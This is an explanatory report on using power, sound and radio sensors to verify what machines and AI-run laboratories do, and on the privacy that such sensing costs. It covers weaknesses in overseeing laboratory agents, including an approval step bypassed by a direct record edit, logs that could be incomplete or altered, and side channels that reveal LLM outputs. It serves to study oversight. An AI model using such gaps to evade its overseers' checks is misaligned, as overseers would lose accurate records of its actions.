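| Top-hat shape, three printers | at least 0.954 |
| Another printer in a noisy university workshop | about 0.5 |

The block was difficult because, unlike the top hat, it had whole layers that repeated, so slices from different parts of the print sounded alike. In the workshop, the microphone picked up people talking near the printer. Bayens and colleagues recommend a directional microphone and sound insulation.

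They also report 100% accuracy with an added sensor that tracks the print head's movement. This is weak evidence about real prints because it comes from only 22 single-layer runs on a different machine, without any plastic.

In a more realistic test, Bayens and colleagues printed the shin-bone part of an artificial knee, with either the right internal pattern or a sparser one that would make the part wear out sooner. The sound revealed the wrong pattern within six minutes, about 4% of the way through the print. They argue that anyone trying to escape detection would have to make a change too small to matter. But they also cite an experiment in which a tiny hole inside a test piece reduced the load it could take by 14%, and they did not test whether their system could detect a change that small.

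### The wall power of a pharmacy machine

The machine most like laboratory equipment in these studies is a pharmaceutical compounder, which pumps measured amounts of liquids into a bag for intravenous feeding. The one Clark, Ransford and colleagues bought at auction for *WattsUpDoc* (2013) had a pump, a scale, pressure sensors and a computer running an old version of Windows. The manufacturer advised owners not to install software updates or other common protections, so an external monitor was an attractive alternative.

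Clark and colleagues placed a small resistor in the wall outlet to measure the current, took 250,000 readings a second and divided them into five-second windows. They infected the compounder with common malware and with programs of their own that recorded keystrokes, opened pop-up windows or took screenshots. They did the same with a computer of the type that controls electrical substations. Unlike the printer monitors, their software was trained on examples of both normal and infected operation.

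| | Compounder | Substation computer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar malicious software | about 94% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar malicious software | 88.5% | 84.9% |
| Share of unfamiliar infections flagged | 92.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of normal windows flagged (calculated) | about 25% | about 4% |

The last row is calculated from the published figures. About 80 of every 100 windows in the compounder test were infected, and the detection software flagged about 74 of those. Clark and colleagues report that 93.5% of all flagged windows were infected, so the software must have flagged about 79, including five of the 20 normal ones. The test produced few false alarms, as they say, only because it contained so little normal operation. A hospital's compounder would be free of malicious software nearly all the time, so at the same error rate and 17,280 windows a day, the detection software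 would raise over 4,000 false alarms daily.

The experiment also tested the compounder's computer rather than its chemistry. Switching on the pump raised the machine's power draw by more than 30%, so pumping is easy to detect with a power meter. Clark and colleagues recorded three mixtures but treated them all as normal, and did not try to distinguish a correct mixture from a wrong one. They also excluded determined, well-funded attackers from the outset.

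Members of the team founded Virta Labs to sell the monitor, according to MPO's *Medical device security is target of malware detection tool* (2015). WeLiveSecurity (2015) reported that two large American hospitals were going to try it.

### DARPA's programme and a robot arm

The US agency DARPA took up the idea on a larger scale in 2015 with a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS). OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016) puts its budget at $36 million, and CIO described it as a four-year programme. LADS focused on small devices with little computing power to spare for security software. Trail of Bits, a security company that took part, explains that such software is also vulnerable if it runs on the same processor as the program it guards. DARPA's *LADS* page lists radio signals, sound, power and heat as possible sources of information. The programme aimed to identify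 the function, or even the single instruction, that a device was carrying out.

DARPA now lists the programme as complete. One of its projects ran from 2016 to 2020 at Georgia Tech and the defence company Northrop Grumman. Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues (2021) say in their final report, *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)*, that their system met all of DARPA's targets in tests at distances of up to 600 feet.

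They also tested it on a small commercial robot arm. They altered the arm's control software so that it occasionally changed a motor's speed at random, and recorded the radio signals from the control board. After learning from only seven normal runs, the monitor detected more than 98.2% of 1,000 altered runs and raised a false alarm on fewer than 0.2% of 1,000 normal ones. This is the strongest result for any of these machines, but the monitor checked the controller's program, not the arm's movements. The test doesn't show whether it would notice a wrong movement command sent to the unaltered program.

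Ryan Shah and colleagues used a smartphone's microphone to recognise a robot's movements from their sound. They studied this as a way to spy on the robot, and did not compare the movements with its instructions.

Zajic and colleagues also checked whether a reference from one device works on another. They trained their monitor on one circuit board and tested it on others of the same model, 30 boards in all. It made no errors, but only because the software corrected for small differences in clock speed. Without the correction, it raised false alarms on nearly every normal run on 13 of the boards. Even a single board needed the correction, because its clock drifted as the room's temperature changed between working hours and night. Motors, pumps and pipes probably differ more from one machine to the next than circuit boards do, and correcting for their differences may be harder.

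### Setting the machine a known task

A verifier can give a device a task with a known signal instead of watching it do its normal work. *EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to attestation, an established procedure in which the verifier sends the device a challenge and the device replies with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of its memory. A compromised device may fake the reply or get it from another machine, so Sehatbakhsh and colleagues record the device's electromagnetic signal during the calculation to check that it did the calculation as specified. They report detecting such cheating with high accuracy, although the receiver has to be close to the device.

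EMMA does not need the device's ordinary work to repeat, because the verifier chooses the task. However, a correct checksum shows only that the right software was in memory during the test, not what the machine made before or afterwards.

Angelos Keromytis, who ran LADS at DARPA, has continued this research at a company called Aether Argus. In 2025, Yilmaz, Khan and colleagues, in *AuthEM*, described a monitor for the small computers that control functions in cars. It compares a device's radio signal with that of a trusted device, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the signal's strength at each frequency. The difference at one frequency is

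D = ½[(μ₁ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + σ₁²/σ₂² − ln(σ₁²/σ₂²) − 1],

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two recordings. D is zero if they match. If the means are equal but σ₁ is twice σ₂, D is about 0.81. A comparison of averages alone would find no difference in that case, and could miss a malicious program that runs only briefly.

The method detected added code more reliably than an earlier method that used only averages, and neighbouring boards did not interfere with it. It also distinguished three chip models. Yilmaz and colleagues used one to represent a counterfeit, but it came from a different product family, so a real counterfeit might be harder to spot. When they replaced the receiver with a less sensitive one, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

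### Repeated jobs and new ones

All these monitors rely on a machine doing much the same thing each time. Clark and colleagues chose the compounder partly because it has only a few functions, and they expect their method would raise many false alarms on an ordinary desktop computer. Bayens and colleagues consider their system best suited to mass production. For implants that differ from patient to patient, they suggest printing a standard implant from time to time and checking its sound. A passed check shows that the printer was working properly at the time, but provides no direct evidence about the implants printed between checks.

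Research laboratories have a bigger problem, because they often run an experiment only once. If a robot fills each of the 96 small wells on a plate with one of four liquids, there are 4⁹⁶ (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible combinations, so a laboratory could never record a reference for each.

One way round this is to recognise individual steps instead of whole jobs, as Faezi and colleagues did with the DNA synthesiser. A similar approach may work for printers. *Use and Misuse of the Power Side Channel in Additive Manufacturing Security* (Gatlin, 2023) found that motor currents were detailed enough to reconstruct the design of a printed object. A verifier could compare such a reconstruction with the declared design without an earlier recording of the same job. But errors add up over a long job, as they do with DNA, and the verifier needs to see the design.

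### When the instructions are harmful

A comparison with a reference can show that a machine departed from its instructions, but not whether the instructions were safe. If the designer of the artificial knee had chosen the weak internal pattern, the reference print would have had it too, and every later copy would have passed. Similarly, a compounder can perfectly follow a recipe with ten times the right dose of potassium. Its computer would be running the usual software, so a monitor trained to detect malicious programs would probably find nothing wrong.

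A monitor can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Moore and colleagues' monitor raised one when they swapped the order of two moves, which might leave the finished part just as strong.

This limitation is less serious for an owner who writes the instructions and worries that outsiders will change them. In an inspection, however, the operator under suspicion may have written the instructions. Someone would first have to judge whether the declared instructions were acceptable, as DNA screening does for sequences. A sensor could then help check that the machine followed them.

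The verifier would also need to know what materials the machine used. A pump may draw nearly the same current for a harmless liquid as for a dangerous one, and a printer's motors make the same movements whatever plastic it uses. Bayens and colleagues therefore added a separate check, in which the customer supplies plastic containing marker particles and looks for them in the finished part with an X-ray scanner. When they tried this on a small model of the artificial knee, using steel particles, the particles showed up clearly in the scan.

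## Laboratories run by AI agents

The monitors tested on printers and pharmacy machines work best when a machine repeats the same job, but an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools and acts on the results, may change the experiment after every round. By late 2026, agents were choosing mixtures, ordering measurements and sending commands to robots in several laboratories. Power and sound sensors might help an overseer check when those machines ran, but would reveal little about the liquids they handled. The accounts of these laboratories report no trials of such monitoring.

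### Recipes from GPT-5

One of the larger experiments took place in Boston, in a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* defines a cloud laboratory as "an automated wet lab run remotely through software". *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the laboratory to OpenAI's GPT-5 model to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in bacterial extract instead of living cells. Over six months, GPT-5 designed experiments for 480 plates, each with 384 small wells. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published one.

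GPT-5 specified what went into the wells but did not command the robots directly. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocols that controlled each instrument. Software checked every design against rules on layout, controls, available reagents and permitted volumes. Some designs failed these checks, so the researchers generated twice as many as they needed.

People decided which reagents to buy, prepared them and loaded them into the machines. Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving each plate. In some rounds they chose among the valid designs at random, and in others they based the choice on another language model's critique or a scoring guide written by experts.

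Ginkgo's software collected data from the runs. In later rounds, GPT-5 received raw measurements, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times, which sometimes grew from 20 hours to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries explaining its analysis and ideas, but these were not an independent record of what the robots had done.

### Measurements within an approved budget

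In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto let an agent run an instrument that separates the components of a liquid sample and measures the mass of their molecules. The agent proposed 28 test mixtures to find which reagents produced the most of an organic dye. Chemists reviewed the plan, and people prepared the plate of mixtures.

A researcher then approved the measurement campaign once, including its goal, instrument method, volume per injection, permitted wells and maximum number of injections. Within these limits, the agent could choose and submit measurements without asking again. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

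The agent's requests had to pass several software checks before they reached the instrument. During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. One of the 12 came before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act, and most of the others were duplicates.

The system stored each tool call with its result, and the agent could not delete records or alter its own call history. However, about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was entered directly in the campaign record without going through the approval step. The researcher wanted this change, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it exposed a weakness in their design.

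### Commands to robots and instruments

Other systems let agents write more of the procedure. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* introduced a standard way for agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a software driver that accepts simple commands to read or set a quantity such as temperature. An agent can send these commands one at a time or put them into a script that later runs without the agent.

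Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to run dilution experiments about three times faster than before. The agent coordinated a plate reader, a robotic arm, several cameras and a liquid handler, which is a robot that measures and moves small volumes of liquid. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilot projects by the consultancy noze, reports that after one poor result the agent discarded the plate and repeated the series over a narrower range without human help. The researchers also created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved.

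People supply information about each device, and the driver enforces safety limits. Anthropic says its model's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, the agent treated errors as a software problem, and researchers had to explain that foam in the samples was causing them. The announcement doesn't specify what records a laboratory should keep or who may change them.

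Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes Google's own system. Its software, VERID, maintains a model of the workbench that includes the identity and volume of the liquid in each container. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) explains that every block of commands must pass a simulation before the robot carries it out. Zhang (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, that the system also keeps video and action logs, and that scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

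### Who can change the record

An overseer who relies on these logs has to trust both the agent and the laboratory. The Toronto system restricts what the agent can do to its own history, which protects the laboratory from a misbehaving agent. But the laboratory runs the servers that hold the records, so a dishonest laboratory could still deceive an outside verifier. The readings that an AI accelerator reports about itself have the same problem.

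None of the accounts describes an agent or a laboratory falsifying a log. The systems' designers wanted to keep agents within the laboratory's limits, not to guard against falsified logs, and a laboratory has good reason to want accurate records for its own research.

Even a log that no one has falsified can be incomplete. Near the end of the Toronto experiment, the software refused one of the agent's requests because someone was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's program. The agent's log might not include such a run. Similarly, a record of the agent's messages may show that it wrote a script but not what the devices did each time the script ran. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the reasons biological experiments can depart from the plan.

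Manufacturers are adding their own monitoring. *How Tecan uses NVIDIA's BioNeMo Agent Toolkit to flag lab risks* (Buntz, 2026) describes agents that monitor readings from laboratory instruments and their surroundings and warn of problems before a run fails. This is useful to the laboratory, but a verifier relying on these agents would have to trust the manufacturer's software and whoever controls it.

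The verifier's own current probe would avoid this dependence, because neither the agent nor the laboratory's software could edit its readings. The verifier would still need to make sure the laboratory had no other instruments out of sight.

### What a separate sensor could confirm

Experiments on other machines suggest that a sensor could show whether an instrument ran, when it started and how long it ran. But no one has published detection or false-alarm rates for the instruments in these agent-run laboratories, so it is unknown how well sensors would work on them.

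The Toronto experiment illustrates how an overseer might use such information. The campaign included 20 injections, but the instrument made another 12 for the same project outside the campaign, 11 of them before the researcher approved it. In simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed that each injection took 15 minutes. At that rate the 32 injections would take eight hours, including three hours for the 12 that the campaign did not count. An overseer could detect those extra runs with a power meter that could recognise the start of a run.

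The researchers in this case had nothing to hide and reported all 32 runs. Other people were also using the instrument, so a meter would have recorded their runs too. The overseer would need every user's records before treating an extra run as suspicious.

A sensor might also show whether a run resembled an earlier one. The Toronto campaign suits this kind of comparison because the agent had to use the approved instrument method for every well, so each run should have followed much the same course. Ginkgo's plates shared many steps, such as a 30-second shake after the robots added the last ingredient, but they contained 29,527 different mixtures, so an overseer would have to recognise individual steps. Ginkgo's software also runs many workflows at once, so a single meter for the laboratory would combine their signals.

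When an agent runs the laboratory, a change from one run to the next often means that the system is working. Zhang reports that Google's agent once appeared to have found a better molecule, until a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. A signature check based on the earlier round might have raised an alarm at this change, although the agent was only correcting a mistake.

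### The same movements with different liquids

Suppose a liquid handler puts 100 microlitres of water into each of eight wells. It adds 100 microlitres of red food dye to the first well, mixes, moves 100 microlitres to the second, and continues along the row. The dye's concentration halves at every step, so the eighth well has 1/256 of the original strength. If the liquid handler repeats the series with blue dye, the motors make the same movements, the pipette draws up the same volumes and the run takes the same time.

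The two runs would differ physically, but only slightly. If the dyes differ in density by 0.1 grams per litre, 100 microlitres of one weigh 0.01 milligrams more than the same volume of the other. That is one part in 100 million of the weight of a one-kilogram pipetting head, and ordinary variation in the motor current would almost certainly hide it. A harmful liquid that flowed like water would be just as hard to detect with the sensor if it replaced one of the dyes.

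Equipment in real laboratories can use the same settings for different samples. Ginkgo's acoustic dispenser, which uses sound to move tiny droplets, had the same liquid setting for all but two of its reagents. In Toronto, the best well contained about 100 times as much dye as some of the others, yet the instrument used one method for all of them. To confirm the dye's identity, the researchers made a reference sample and compared the two, and three chemists reviewed the agent's interpretation. Power and sound measurements don't provide comparable chemical evidence.

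Some liquids affect how a robot moves. noze reports that Genentech's agent settled on a pipetting speed of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution. At those speeds, moving 100 microlitres takes 0.7 seconds for water and 10 seconds for the protein solution, a difference that a current probe could plausibly detect. The slower speed would suggest that the liquid needed gentler handling, but it wouldn't identify the protein. Many solutions also behave much like water, so pipetting speed might not distinguish them from it.

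A machine can also follow a faulty design perfectly. While designing one of the Ginkgo plates, GPT-5 wrote code with a unit error that made the converted volumes a thousand times too small, and every well ended up with only the sugars glucose and ribose. Smith and colleagues discovered the mistake only after the run. A sensor might have shown that the robots dispensed less than usual, but the run would still have matched its declared design.

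### Checks on materials and people

Other checks could provide some of the information that power and sound lack. The table compares them.

| Check | What it can help establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence screening | Whether DNA resembles a known hazard | Unfamiliar designs and materials other than DNA |
| Reagent inventory | Which materials the laboratory has and uses | Unlisted or mislabelled materials |
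| Camera | Containers, labels, colours and visible movements | The identity of colourless liquids |
| Human approval | Whether the plan is acceptable | Later changes and wrong contents |
| Customer check | Who is using the laboratory | What a legitimate customer does there |
| Power or sound sensor | Whether and when a machine ran | Which liquids it handled |

Sequence screening can miss unfamiliar designs, partly because official lists of hazards are short. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 regulated agents and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 items if export-controlled ones are included. Screening also doesn't help with a dilution series that contains no DNA.

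An inventory gives more direct evidence of which liquids a robot used. At Ginkgo, the software accepted only reagents on the laboratory's list, and the data included their lot numbers. These records are reliable as long as the bottles contain what their labels say. Google's VERID also stores the identity of each liquid, but if someone loaded the wrong bottle, the software would probably carry the error through every later step.

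A camera would tell the red dye from the blue one immediately. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes a camera system that checks whether someone has set up a robot's work surface correctly. The check takes about two seconds, and the system doesn't control the robot, so it is independent of the software that runs the experiment. But it doesn't measure liquid volumes or detect a single missing pipette tip, and it stops checking once the run begins. Combined with a power sensor, such a camera could help show what the robot had in front of it and when it moved, though nobody appears to have tested the two together.

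The value of human approval depends on the information people receive. The Toronto researcher set limits on methods and wells, but Liu and colleagues describe their software checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that the checks control what reaches the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. The researchers suggest adding a separate agent to assess chemical safety before a person approves a campaign.

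### Recommendations for cloud laboratories

Customers of a cloud laboratory may never visit it, so it is more important for the laboratory to know who they are and what they want to do. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that cloud laboratories complicate export controls, part of its wider concern about the spread of chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, July 2026) adds that agents could make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain by coordinating biological design software with laboratory automation.

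Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity expert, has called on the US government to issue guidance on biosecurity practices for cloud laboratories. Her proposal is one of several recommendations published by the Federation of American Scientists, according to World Pharma Today. The United States has no single law on laboratory biosecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, with enforceable penalties mainly for work on certain listed agents and toxins.

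Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* summarises a US plan to require federally funded institutions to get DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. The government would enforce the rule instead of relying on institutions' own assurances. A cloud laboratory could run similar checks on its customers, but these checks would not show whether its robots later followed the approved plan.

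None of these recommendations calls for power meters, microphones or other physical sensors on laboratory instruments. That is understandable, because the most urgent question for biosecurity is usually what someone is making, which is hard to determine from such sensors' readings.

The number of sites also affects how practical sensors would be. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that people have exaggerated the number of cloud laboratories and that biosecurity efforts should focus on the greatest risks. Fitting sensors at a few large sites might be manageable. However, Anthropic says its standard can cut the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, so agents may soon run instruments in many ordinary laboratories that are not on any list of cloud laboratories.

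## What the same measurements cost in privacy and secrecy

A signal detailed enough to reveal prohibited work may also reveal permitted work that the operator has good reason to keep secret. Better monitoring can increase this risk. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concludes that a verifier should combine a power meter with other sensors, such as an antenna beside the rack. But Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna to work out the layers of neural networks through a concrete wall, so a thief could use much the same equipment as a verifier.

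Monitoring could reduce the privacy or secrecy of AI companies, the people who use their models, laboratories with unpublished products, and staff who work near the sensors. Companies and laboratories would probably have some say in the terms of monitoring, but users and staff might have none.

### Model designs and schedules

A slow meter on a building's supply could still reveal a company's secrets, even though it can't pick up a model's individual layers. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rate of training steps depends on the size of the model, the batch size, how the operator divides the work among chips, the network and the hardware. A competitor who already knew the hardware could use the rate to narrow down the rest.

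Months of readings would also show when a training run started, how often it broke down and when it ended. That could help a competitor predict a product launch, or a rival government judge how far a military project had progressed.

### What users write

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. The router's choice depends on the text, so anyone who learns which experts were active also learns something about what the user wrote or the model answered.

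Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much text can be recovered from a model's choice of experts. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that picks four of 32 experts in each layer, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from those choices. On new 32-token passages, the second network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly, or about 29 per passage.

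The choice of experts can carry far more information than is needed to identify a token, which makes the result less surprising. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts out of 32, equivalent to 15.1 bits of information per layer and at most 363 bits over 24 layers. The router doesn't use all combinations equally, which lowers the limit to 206 bits by Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones, accuracy fell, but the network still recovered part of the text.

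Nuriyev and Kulp started with an exact record of the choices. They think power or electromagnetic measurements could plausibly supply one, but did not test this. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) recovered such patterns from running models, using software on machines that the attacker shared with the victim. They report a 99.8% success rate in inferring patients' private inputs in healthcare records and 92.8% in reconstructing the model's responses. They used hardware counters and shared memory, which an outside meter can't access.

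A physical sensor has also revealed what a model was writing, though on a much smaller machine. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a magnetic probe against the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters. In 97.2% of cases, their software identified which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model was producing, compared with 2% for guessing. For words the software had not been trained on, its top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possible tokens, included the correct one 67% of the time. It could also reconstruct the gist of prompts.

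A data-centre accelerator would be a harder target because it serves many users at once. Ding and colleagues found that even with one user, the model groups a prompt's tokens by expert, so an observer learns only how many tokens each expert processed. Mixing many users' requests should obscure the pattern further. Nobody appears to have recovered text from a current probe on a data-centre accelerator or from a building's power meter. Still, Nuriyev and Kulp think companies should guard a model's choices of experts as carefully as users' text, and a verifier with a fast sensor close to the chip would be wise to treat its recordings the same way.

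### Laboratory products and laboratory staff

A recording that helps an overseer check a declared DNA sequence would also reveal most of an undeclared one. Faezi and colleagues identified about 88% of the bases from a synthesiser's sound. That would be a serious leak for a biotechnology company with an unpublished drug candidate, since a competitor with its own laboratory could test the remaining possibilities. A power meter might show how many strands the company was making and how long they were, even if it revealed nothing about the sequence.

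Microphones also record people. When Bayens and colleagues recorded a 3D printer in a university workshop, they picked up nearby conversations, which were only a nuisance to them. In a company laboratory, a similar recording could contain personnel matters, business plans or complaints about the management. A contact microphone on the machine would avoid picking up most of this speech.

A power meter on a laboratory bench could show when the first person starts work, how long the breaks are and, if each bench has a regular user, who stays late. No published study seems to have measured how much such a meter reveals about staff. The best evidence on power meters and personal habits comes from homes, where the issue has already led to a lawsuit.

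### Heat from a house

American courts have considered whether the government may freely collect what escapes from a building. In 1992, federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at home in Florence, Oregon. They scanned the house with a thermal imager from a car across the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

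In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The agents would therefore normally have needed a warrant before they switched on the imager.

The government had argued that the imager detected only heat leaving the outside of the house. The majority answered that a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound leaving a house, and that accepting the argument would leave homeowners at the mercy of advancing technology. It also said the crudeness of the image did not matter, because in a home "all details are intimate details". The majority held that the government conducts a search when it uses a device not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

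The microphone argument applies equally to radio waves or fan noise from a data centre, but the rest of the reasoning depends on the building being a home. The majority distinguished an earlier case, in which the government had photographed a Dow Chemical plant from the air, partly because an industrial complex does not have the same protection as a home.

### Electricity every fifteen minutes

Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity company, replaced residents' old meters with smart meters and did not let them refuse. The new meters recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and the city kept the data for up to three years. The digital-rights group EFF points out that such a meter produces 2,880 readings a month, while an old one produced one.

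A group of residents sued the city of Naperville, saying that its smart-meter readings revealed when people were at home, when they slept and ate, which appliances they owned and when they charged their cars. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that collecting the data was a search because it was at least as revealing as the scan of Kyllo's house. The case had not gone to trial, so the judges assumed that the residents' description of the data was true.

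The judges rejected the city's argument that residents had voluntarily shared their data by buying electricity, writing that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all".

The residents still lost, because the judges found the search reasonable. The electricity company's employees collected the data without intending to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. Smart meters also helped restore power after failures, let the company charge less when demand was low, and saved on home visits. But the judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access.

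### Companies and treaties

Neither case settles what a verifier may measure at a data centre. Both concern homes, and a company has a weaker claim to privacy than a family does. But the Naperville judges allowed the meters largely because nobody was looking for offences, and a verifier would be looking for them. A site meter that takes two readings a second would also collect 1,800 times as much data as Naperville's did.

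The Fourth Amendment restricts only the American government, so it would not protect a data centre in China from Chinese officials, or an American company's secrets from a foreign inspector who took them home. An agreement between countries would need its own rules on what inspectors may collect and keep. The United States has combined a treaty with Fourth Amendment protections before. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress required officials to obtain either the owner's consent or a warrant before international inspectors could enter a private plant.

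Consent would probably resolve most objections from companies, which could accept monitoring as a condition of buying chips or operating at all. It would do less for staff and users. The Naperville judges' remark about choice applies fairly well to an employee who must either work beside a sensor or resign.

### How little data would be enough

The simplest protection is to record less. The next table compares the meters in Naperville with the sensors that Gargiulo and Kulp, Rahman and Tajdari, and Kimpson and colleagues used for AI, assuming each one runs all day.

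| Sensor | Readings per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on one accelerator, 10 million readings a second | 864 billion | 97% accuracy in telling training from other work |
| The same recordings, thinned to 38,000 a second | 3.3 billion | 94.6% accuracy |
| Nine telemetry readings from one chip, once a second | 778,000 | 98.2% accuracy |
| Site meter, two readings a second | 173,000 | Over 90% of undisguised large runs detected, in simulation |
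| Household smart meter, every 15 minutes | 96 | Household routines, according to the residents |

No analysis can extract more information from a meter's readings than they contain. If each reading has 4,096 possible values, it carries at most 12 bits, so the site meter collects no more than 24 bits a second. A good language model can compress English text to roughly three bits per token, so a large site that generated a million tokens a second would produce about three million bits of text a second. The meter could capture at most eight millionths of that, which poses practically no privacy risk to users of a busy commercial service.

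The same calculation is much less reassuring for a probe, which at 38,000 readings a second could collect up to 456,000 bits a second from a single accelerator. If the accelerator generated 3,000 tokens a second, their text would take up only about 9,000 bits a second. The sampling rate therefore doesn't prevent someone from recovering the text, though this doesn't show that anyone could.

Slow sampling therefore protects users well, but does little to hide a company's training schedule, which changes over hours and weeks. It also limits what a verifier can check. A site meter misses the short optimizer update, and Kimpson's signature check on a single accelerator used about 200,000 readings a second. A verifier who needs to confirm that only the declared work ran may need a faster sensor and another way to protect the recordings.

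### Reporting only a verdict

A monitor could analyse the signal on site and send the verifier only the result. One yes-or-no answer a day would reveal at most 365 bits a year, about the theoretical maximum for the expert choices behind a single token. Cankaya proposes something similar for sensors that guard against data smuggling. They would check whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sound, and would send the verifier only an alarm.

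How much privacy this provides depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. An alarm leads to questions, and the operator may have to show records or code to prove its innocence. Combining many measurement windows before raising an alarm, as Kimpson and colleagues do, should spare innocent sites most of these demands.

A verifier who sees only verdicts also finds it harder to notice a faulty monitor, such as one with a badly set threshold. Kimpson's remedy of testing the monitor on workloads known to be training would still work, because the verifier can tell from the verdict alone whether the monitor responded.

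Both sides would also have to agree on which question the monitor answers and keep to it. A monitor that reports whether a site is training a large model could, after a software update, report whether the site is running a particular competitor's model. That answer would still be a single bit, but it would be much more useful to a spy.

### Green and red lights for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The gamma rays from a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement would also reveal details of its design. An information barrier is a closed system that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether it meets them, usually with a green or red light.

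In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. The equipment measured a classified plutonium component from a nuclear weapon and checked six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount. The visitors saw only lights showing whether the component passed each check. British and Norwegian laboratories later designed a barrier together and tested it in a 2009 exercise in Norway, using radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon.

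These trials showed that a barrier can give a useful answer without displaying the secret measurement. Getting both sides to trust the equipment proved harder. The host must be sure that the box isn't storing or transmitting secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the green light depends on what is in the container. Each would like to be the last to handle the box before the measurement. A common proposal is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. No arms-control treaty has yet made information barriers part of routine warhead inspections.

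Researchers at Princeton found a way to avoid collecting the secret in the first place. Suppose that n₀ neutrons would reach a detector through a genuine warhead. The owner secretly preloads the detector with N − n₀ counts, where N is a number both sides know. If n neutrons then arrive during the test, the detector shows

(N − n₀) + n.

For a genuine warhead, n is about equal to n₀, so every detector shows about N and the inspector learns nothing else. If the owner has changed the warhead, some detectors show counts that are too high or too low. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the suspect item and which on a trusted one, so an owner who preloaded false numbers would risk being caught. In a 2016 test, the method distinguished different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

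Nobody appears to have built an equivalent for a power meter, and building one might be difficult. A warhead stays the same during a measurement, while an AI site changes its work all the time and a monitor would have to run for months. Every new kind of declared work could need a new reference and perhaps new software, which both sides would have to inspect again.

### Who can trust the box

Joint inspection works best for simple equipment. Both sides can test a current probe with a known current and trace the cable that leaves it. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, so a hidden function could be almost impossible to find. Cankaya assumes that neither side will trust a digital chip from the other, even after inspecting it. In that design, both sides check the verifier's analogue sensors at random, but they don't both have to trust any digital part.

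The design relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. It is practically impossible to recover the data from a good hash or to find other data with the same hash. Devices on the network cables would record what the computers were doing and give the verifier only signed hashes of the recordings. The operator would keep the recordings. Later the verifier could pick some at random, and the operator would have to feed them into an isolated computer system on its own site, which would disclose only what the two sides had agreed on. If the operator had altered a recording, its hash wouldn't match the one the verifier held.

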